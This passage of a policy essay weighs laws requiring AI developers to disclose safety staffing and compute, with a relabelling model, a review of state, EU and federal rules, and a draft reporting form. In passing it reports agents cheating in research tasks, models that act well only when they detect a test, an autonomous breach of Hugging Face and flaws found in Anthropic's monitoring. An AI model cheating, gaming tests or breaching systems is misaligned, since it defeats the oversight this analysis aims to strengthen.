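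*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) later found a similar difference in cost. Agents worked on ten faults in small models, such as deception and flattery, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. The agents had an advantage, because they could revise their methods after seeing the results and the people could not. The study excluded the 2.4 percent of attempts in which agents cheated.

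These problems had scores that a computer could check. When Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best methods on a larger model with Anthropic's own training systems, they found no clear improvement. So it would be wrong to count an agent as a researcher. But if the invented company replaced 50 of its 150 safety researchers with agents, its safety share would fall to about 2 percent, and readers could not tell whether it was doing more or less safety research.

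### A simple model of relabelling

A simple model can illustrate when pressure to report more safety leads to more safety work, though its numbers do not describe any real company. Suppose a developer gains *b* for each unit of safety it adds to its report, perhaps through easier recruitment or better press. It can add *r* units of real work, which cost *cr*²/2, or relabel *l* units of existing work, which costs *kl*²/2. The quantities are squared because each further unit costs more than the last, as the developer makes the easiest hires and the most plausible reclassifications first.

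The developer chooses *r* and *l* to make its net gain as large as possible:

*b*(*r* + *l*) − *cr*²/2 − *kl*²/2

It keeps adding real work until the next unit costs as much as it brings in. The next unit costs *cr*, so it stops when *cr* = *b*, which gives *r* = *b*/*c*. In the same way, it stops relabelling at *l* = *b*/*k*. The real share of the reported increase is *r*/(*r* + *l*), which simplifies to *k*/(*c* + *k*). With *b* = 12 and *c* = 4, the results are:

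| Cost of relabelling, *k* | Real work added | Work relabelled | Reported increase | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 12 | 15 | 20% |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 50% |
| 12 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 75% |

Outside checks raise *k*. A developer that expects an auditor to read its job records and talk to its staff has to do more to disguise ordinary training as safety, and it risks a penalty if it fails. In this model, the checks reduce relabelling, so the published figure rises by less, but they don't increase real work, which stays at 3 in every row. Stronger public pressure, a higher *b*, would increase real work and relabelling in the same proportion. A government that wanted more safety work and accurate figures would therefore need both pressure and checks.

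A target changes this result. Suppose the developer must report 6 more units to reach a required level and gains nothing from going further. The cheapest mix has the same real share as before for each value of *k*, so real work is 1.2 units when *k* is 1 and 4.5 when *k* is 12. Checks now lead to more safety work, because the developer has to replace relabeled work with real work to reach the target. About three-quarters of the research that firms reported in response to China's tax cut was real, and those firms faced an audit. That matches a *k* about three times as large as *c*, but safety may well be easier to relabel than manufacturers' research.

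The model leaves out a lot. It assumes that every unit of real work is equally valuable, and that readers reward relabelled work as much as real work even when they suspect relabelling. If readers trusted audited figures more, checks would raise *b* as well as *k* and so increase real work. The model has only one developer, so it can't show developers copying their rivals' levels. It also leaves out the effort of compiling the figures and any safety work the developer would have added anyway. Finally, it assumes that *b* is positive. If investors saw safety spending as waste, *b* could be negative, and the developer would gain by cutting safety work or classifying it as something else.

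### Who might push the figure up

Recruiting is probably the best reason to think that *b* is positive. Demand for leading AI researchers far exceeds supply, and Anthropic's commitment to safety appears to have attracted some top engineers, according to Fortune (2025). But those engineers chose the company without seeing a safety ratio, so its reputation was evidently enough. Some researchers also can't switch employers quickly. Fortune reported that Google DeepMind was holding some of them to noncompete agreements lasting six to twelve months.

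Current staff could use the figures in arguments they are already having. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety concerns and now runs the AI Futures Project, has given invited talks to employees at AI companies. He said the companies constantly discuss internally whether they should stop (Mills, 2026, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*). Employees who want a bigger safety team would have a stronger case if a rival's published safety share were three times their own company's.

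Journalists would use the numbers. Olson built a critical column on a rough headcount, and official figures would be easier to write about and harder for companies to dismiss. Executives might then raise a low figure before it was first published to avoid embarrassment. Dean and Larsen also expect that legal responsibility for the figures would make chief executives and boards check what their own companies were doing.

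The evidence on whether embarrassment changes companies' behavior is mixed. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute and has an interest in believing its safety grades work, said the survey behind them was already affecting companies' internal discussions. More than half of the companies now answer the survey, after almost none showed interest at first. But the institute's report also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development near dangerous levels of capability, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. A poor safety ratio might not prevent such retreats either, since poor grades did not.

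Investors are more likely to press AI developers for better models than for more safety spending. Mills points out that companies seeking multi-trillion-dollar stock market valuations have to keep offering better models to justify them. Competition adds to this pressure, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that it draws both human and AI labour away from safety research and towards capabilities.

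Disclosure could weaken that competitive pressure if each developer were willing to show restraint as long as its rivals did. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that audited reports would let a company prove how much of its compute goes to AI research. A developer that wanted to move compute into safety could then check that its rivals were doing the same. Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest in a blog version of their proposal that this trust could start a "race to the top". That might happen, but only among developers that already want to slow down and lack confidence in each other. A developer that wants to win would learn how little its rivals were spending on safety.

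### How a published ratio could do harm

Rivals' figures could also persuade a careful developer to spend less on safety. Suppose one developer has a research budget of $20 billion and spends 8 percent of it on safety, while two smaller ones have $5 billion each and spend 2 percent. The average of the three ratios is 4 percent. If all three come to regard that as normal and move to it, the two smaller developers double their safety spending, but the large one halves its own, and the total falls by a third, from $1.8 billion to $1.2 billion. The most generous Indian firms cut back similarly after the 2 percent rule.

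Disclosure could falsely reassure people even if no developer changes its spending. A hospital administrator or legislator who reads that 16 percent of a developer's staff work on safety may assume that someone has worked out how many people the job needs, but nobody has. They might then settle for the figure instead of asking harder questions about what the developer's tests found and who can stop a release.

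Pressure over headcounts could also lead companies to keep safety teams for show, with no say over releases. Dean and Larsen note that figures can mislead unintentionally, for example when a company misclassifies capability research. A headcount also gives a department a reason to keep people whose project has ended.

More efficient safety work would make the figures look worse. If the invented company's researchers found a way to run their experiments on half as many chips, safety spending would fall by $50 million, from 2.5 to 2.0 percent of the total. A published ratio might encourage the company to spend the savings on more experiments, which would be sensible, but it might also discourage the researchers from looking for savings.

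Convergence is probably the most serious of these dangers, because it could lead the developer that does the most safety work to do less. False reassurance is more likely but easier to counter, since reports could include test results and describe the safety team's authority. Developers with very low figures would probably respond to the pressure by hiring some safety staff and relabelling a good deal of existing work as safety.

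### Whether more spending buys more safety

In Gan's model, a developer that moves compute from customers to safety research early in the period lowers the risk of catastrophe. If racing ahead at full speed carried a 75 percent risk, the move would cut it to 51 percent, and a 25 percent risk would fall to 14 percent. These are scenario figures, like Gan's compute shares, and the model can't be evidence that safety research works because it assumes that the research produces knowledge that reduces every later danger. Extra safety compute also lowers the risk relatively little in the model if much of the progress on safety would happen without it.

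The timing of the research matters as well as the amount. In Gan's model, safety knowledge gained early is worth more because it protects against everything that follows. Two developers could report the same average safety share over four years but get quite different protection if one did most of its safety research in the first year and the other did most of it in the last.

A developer with a higher safety ratio can do less safety research before each new model if it releases models more often. *Against racing to AGI* argues that hurried developers have less time for safety research at each level of capability. Suppose two developers each spend $6 billion a year on research. One puts 5 percent into safety and releases a new model every twelve months, so it spends $300 million on safety research between models. The other puts in 8 percent but releases a model every six months, so it spends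 $240 million.

More money also helps less if it pays for several safeguards with the same weakness. Suppose a developer has three safeguards and each fails in one dangerous situation out of ten. If the failures are unrelated, all three fail together in one situation out of a thousand. If they share a cause, such as a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test, all three could fail in the same one situation out of ten, and the second and third safeguards would add nothing. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) found that many common techniques, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, plausibly share such weaknesses. Some less common techniques avoid them but have a high "safety tax", meaning that the developer gives up more performance or money to use them.

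Much of that tax would never appear in a safety budget. If the invented company held back a model for a month to fix a dangerous fault, and the model would have earned $500 million in that time, the delay would cost twice the company's annual safety spending, but its published safety ratio would still be 2.5 percent.

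## What AI law requires now, and how a disclosure rule could be written

The main American laws on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models mostly require documents, such as plans for managing severe risks, summaries of tests and reports of serious incidents. None of them requires developers to publish what they spend on safety or how many people work on it. A mandate covering spending and staffing would be new, but legislators could borrow many of its provisions from laws they have already passed.

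### State laws

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Before releasing a model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

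The framework has to cover ten topics. The closest to staffing is internal governance, meaning how the company ensures that its employees follow the plan. A developer can describe this without giving any numbers.

SB 53 may even discourage companies from volunteering safety spending or staffing figures. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If OpenAI had written its 20 percent compute pledge into such a framework, California's Attorney General could have sued over the missing compute, so a cautious lawyer would keep promises like that out of the document. The law also bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. That ban would probably cover an invented safety headcount, but not one that a company calculated in good faith under a generous definition of safety staff.

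SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but its new protections apply only to employees who assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents. An accountant who noticed that the company had relabelled ordinary training as safety work might have to rely on California's older, more general whistleblower law. A spending disclosure rule could fix this by protecting finance and personnel staff too.

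The public has little evidence yet of how well developers comply with SB 53. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives developers' reports of serious incidents and of the risks from using their own models internally, but the public can't request these reports. The office must produce annual summaries from January 2027, but they will combine incidents and leave out companies' names. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that a class action against OpenAI over an autonomous breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, cites the law. The case may reveal little about whether developers follow the disclosure rules, because it also relies on a computer-access law and only the Attorney General can recover SB 53's penalties.

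New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies much of California's wording. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, rather than California's 15 days, and raises the maximum penalty for repeat violations to $3 million.

The RAISE Act also has a provision that could lead to staffing disclosure without a new law. Every two years, large developers must file a statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The statement must include names, addresses, owners and contacts, along with any other information the office requires. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) notes that the office can also make rules. The office could perhaps ask for safety headcounts. Developers would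 probably object that the legislature wanted a register of companies, not an inspection of their budgets. Even if they answered, the answers might never become public.

Requirements for outside checks have been harder to pass than requirements to publish information. CSIS reports that California and New York both considered requiring third-party evaluations but dropped the idea from the final text. Illinois legislators kept an audit requirement in SB 315, which they passed in 2026.

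### Europe and Congress

The EU's code of practice comes closest to regulating safety resources. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give the people responsible for severe risks appropriate staff, money, information and compute. But the code doesn't set amounts or require companies to publish them. The full risk documents go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules. The public gets summaries at most, and companies can remove sensitive commercial information from those.

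The code is voluntary, though signing it is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The AI Office could still ask a signatory how it decided that its resources were appropriate. It could do so much more effectively if it had comparable figures for several companies over several years.

In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would write much of what the state laws require into federal law and add regular checks by licensed auditors. It would also require employers to estimate what share of the job losses in a mass layoff is due to AI. Its sponsors are evidently willing to require some staffing figures, but the draft's main duties for frontier developers don't include reporting safety headcounts.

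The draft could also stop a state from acting first. For three years it would block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and developers could argue that a requirement to report safety research spending is such a law. But the draft may never pass. Duball describes Congress as at an impasse and President Trump as opposed to legislation.

### The White House accord

Trump has instead relied on a voluntary accord that six companies signed on 29 September 2026. It calls for four layers of protection: controls on the models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives reports from all of them (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

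Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX each agreed in December to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a first board committee review by then. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

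The published deadlines don't specify the size of the internal team, so a team of three people would satisfy them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. OpenAI's far more specific compute pledge is a reason not to expect too much from such promises.

The accord could still make a later disclosure law easier to implement. If each company already has an outside auditor with access to its records, that auditor could check the safety headcount with modest extra work. Mascellino reports that, according to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

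### One ratio or several figures

A legislature would have to decide what developers report, who sees it and who checks it. The main options each deal with a different weakness:

| Design | Weakness it addresses | Trade secrets and security | Administrative work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One safety ratio | Readers can't compare long reports | Reveals very little | Low, once the definition is settled |
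| Table of categories | A single total hides relabelling | Shows how a company divides its staff and compute | Moderate |
| Table beside incidents and test results | Inputs don't show whether the work succeeded | Details of failures could help attackers | High, but existing laws require part of it |
| Regulator-only reports | Companies fear exposing their plans | Low risk unless the reports leak | About the same as for public reports |
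| Outside audit | Companies can misstate their own figures | Another organisation sees sensitive records | High |

A single ratio would suit a journalist or a job applicant, but a developer could raise it just by widening the definition of safety. A table of categories would make this harder to hide but would also reveal more, such as a very small security team, which might interest an attacker. South Korea has accepted this risk for hundreds of companies. An AI law could reduce it by combining security with another category or using a range instead of an exact figure.

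Reporting incidents and test results alongside the spending and staffing figures would help readers judge whether the resources achieved anything. The usefulness of incident counts would depend heavily on how the rule defined an incident. Most of SB 53's categories require death, injury or other catastrophic harm, so a developer could report zero for years while having many close calls. The Great American AI Act's definition doesn't require actual harm, so it would give readers more information. As with South Korea's cyber incidents, though, a low count beside a small safety team might only mean that fewer people were looking for incidents.

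### Public or confidential

Developers have reasonable objections to publishing how they use their compute. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that a competitor could learn about a new training run long before the model's release. It also warns that if one company visibly moved compute towards internal AI research, rivals might feel compelled to speed up theirs. It suggests publishing only high-level summaries, delaying the release of sensitive details, or giving those details to regulators and trusted outsiders in confidence.

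An annual average published after a six-month delay would reveal much less to competitors than a monthly series. It would also avoid the problem with Anthropic's estimate for a single week in July.

Confidential reporting solves more of the secrecy problem, but it would work only if the regulator had the time and expertise to study the reports and was willing to act on them. The best compromise is probably for developers to publish totals and broad categories and give the regulator the underlying records.

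A disclosure law should have a stricter redaction rule than SB 53. That California law lets developers redact trade secrets from published documents if they describe and justify the redaction and keep the original for five years. This works reasonably well for a long safety framework, where most of the text remains, but in a table with six rows, a developer could redact the figure readers most need. A disclosure law should therefore list the totals that companies may never redact.

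### A possible form

The invented company from the previous section had 150 safety researchers, 400 people working on misuse and harmful content, and 250 in security. Suppose that in 2029 it starts to count the time its product engineers spend on safety, equal to 60 full-time staff the year before. Its filing might look like this, where a chip-hour is one chip running for an hour:

| | 2028, as first published | 2028, restated | 2029 |
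|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research, FTEs | 150 | 210 | 215 |
| Misuse and harmful content, FTEs | 400 | 400 | 410 |
| Security, FTEs | 250 | 250 | 255 |
| Departures from safety research teams | 15 | 15 | 40 |
| Million chip-hours requested for safety research | 80 | 80 | 120 |
| Million chip-hours granted | 50 | 50 | 54 |

The restated figure shows that safety research staff grew by 2.4 percent, although comparing the first and last columns would suggest 43 percent. Meanwhile, departures more than doubled, and the company went from refusing 38 percent of the computing that safety researchers requested to refusing 55 percent. A headcount alone would have shown growth and hidden both of these problems.

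Every item in the form has a drawback. Fixed categories make companies comparable, but research changes quickly, and a definition from 2028 may fit poorly by 2030. SB 53 already has a state department recommend updates to its main definitions every year, and a spending law could do the same. The form should also have a separate row for work that serves both safety and capability, so that regulators don't have to assign every training run to one or the other. But developers might put anything awkward there, and at the invented company that row could hold $1 billion, ten times what the company spends on compute for safety research.

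Taking FTE counts from payroll makes it hard for a company to report employees it doesn't have, as it did for American nursing homes. But payroll leaves out contractors and AI agents, so those would each need a separate row, and the company would still have to estimate how product engineers divide their time between safety and other work.

Usage logs are the natural source for figures on safety compute, but someone has to label each job as safety work or not. That will often be the researcher who runs the job or a manager who knows which label looks better. Setting up the labelling system would probably be the scheme's largest administrative cost. The logs would also show in detail what a company was training, so only the auditor and perhaps the regulator should see them.

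Turnover figures can identify individuals. If a team of three loses one person, people in the industry will know who it was, so the law should require developers to combine the figures for very small teams. It should also count researchers who move to a capability team as departures, since the safety team has still lost them.

The row for refused compute comes closest to what went wrong at OpenAI, where executives routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests. It is also the easiest to manipulate. Researchers could ask for twice what they need, and managers could tell them not to put requests in writing. Some refusals are sensible, because no company can run every experiment. Also publishing the refusal rate for capability research would show whether safety researchers were refused more often than their colleagues. The refusal figure for safety research might still be more reliable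 if only the regulator saw it, because staff and managers would have less reason to distort it to influence public opinion.

Restating an earlier year takes extra work, and it may be impossible if the company kept poor records. A company could also choose a new definition that lowers its earlier figures, making its growth look larger. The form should therefore show the original figure beside the restated one.

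Outside assurance is the most expensive item after the labelling system, and the company being audited usually pays the auditor. To protect auditors' independence, the Great American AI Act draft would license them and let a federal agency order extra audits. It would also give auditors access to unredacted material, subject to reasonable security rules set by developers. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, so audits might help even before the auditor finds anything.

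The overall cost should be manageable because only a few companies would have to file. Penalties would need more thought, because a fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any developer above SB 53's $500 million threshold. South Korea's much smaller fine was enough to get nearly every company to file, but many of the filings contained errors.

### Reporting risks instead of resources

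Some people who favour much more transparency would start with evidence of risk rather than spending and staffing. The essay *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* proposes that each developer publish a report containing all the significant evidence about how dangerous its current and near-future models are. (A safety case is a developer's argument that its model is safe.) The report would cover incidents, whether the company kept its safety commitments, what relevant employees think about the risks, and where the evidence is too thin to rule out a danger. Independent experts would review the report and say publicly whether its redactions hid anything important.

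The essay prefers risk reports to safety cases because people who have to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for evidence that it isn't. It takes seriously the objections that developers should bear the burden of proof and that "no compelling evidence of risk" sounds like permission to go ahead, but says companies would probably write bad safety cases and carry on. It also concedes that full risk reports would be fairly expensive and complex, and suggests starting with pilots. One version would require the full report only once AI could substantially speed up AI research, for example by making progress in algorithms 1.5 times faster. A commenter objected that companies could exploit such an imprecise trigger to delay for a long time.

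Charnock and colleagues propose more specific disclosures about how developers use their own models internally. They would ask developers how long the models work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how the developers have tried to defeat their own safeguards. Their examples include how developers divide some internal computing between models, but not safety budgets or headcount.

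These questions address the danger much more directly than a spending figure does. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Knowing how many people Anthropic employed on monitoring would not have revealed any of them. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored employees' concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face breach. Interviews with staff for a risk report might have uncovered those concerns, even if the security budget looked adequate.

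Spending and staffing data would still add information, because risk reports depend on what a company chooses to investigate. The essay raises the concern that transparency could lead companies to avoid gathering bad news. A company has payroll records even if it decides not to run a worrying test. If it stopped looking for a certain kind of danger, a drop in the number of people working on it might be the first sign visible from outside.

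The figures would also help readers check whether a company can do what its risk report describes. Suppose a company reports that people review every serious alert from its monitoring software. If alerts have tripled and the number of reviewers has fallen by half, each reviewer now has six times as many to handle. An auditor would need both the staffing table and the description of the safeguard to know to ask whether anyone still reads the alerts properly.

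A legislature that could require only one of the two would do better to require risk reports. Adding a table of staff, compute and turnover to a risk report would cost much less than creating a separate system, since the same auditor could check both. One commenter on the essay suggested that this information would also be useful if a government later required or subsidised safety research, because the government would need to see more of the research it was paying for.
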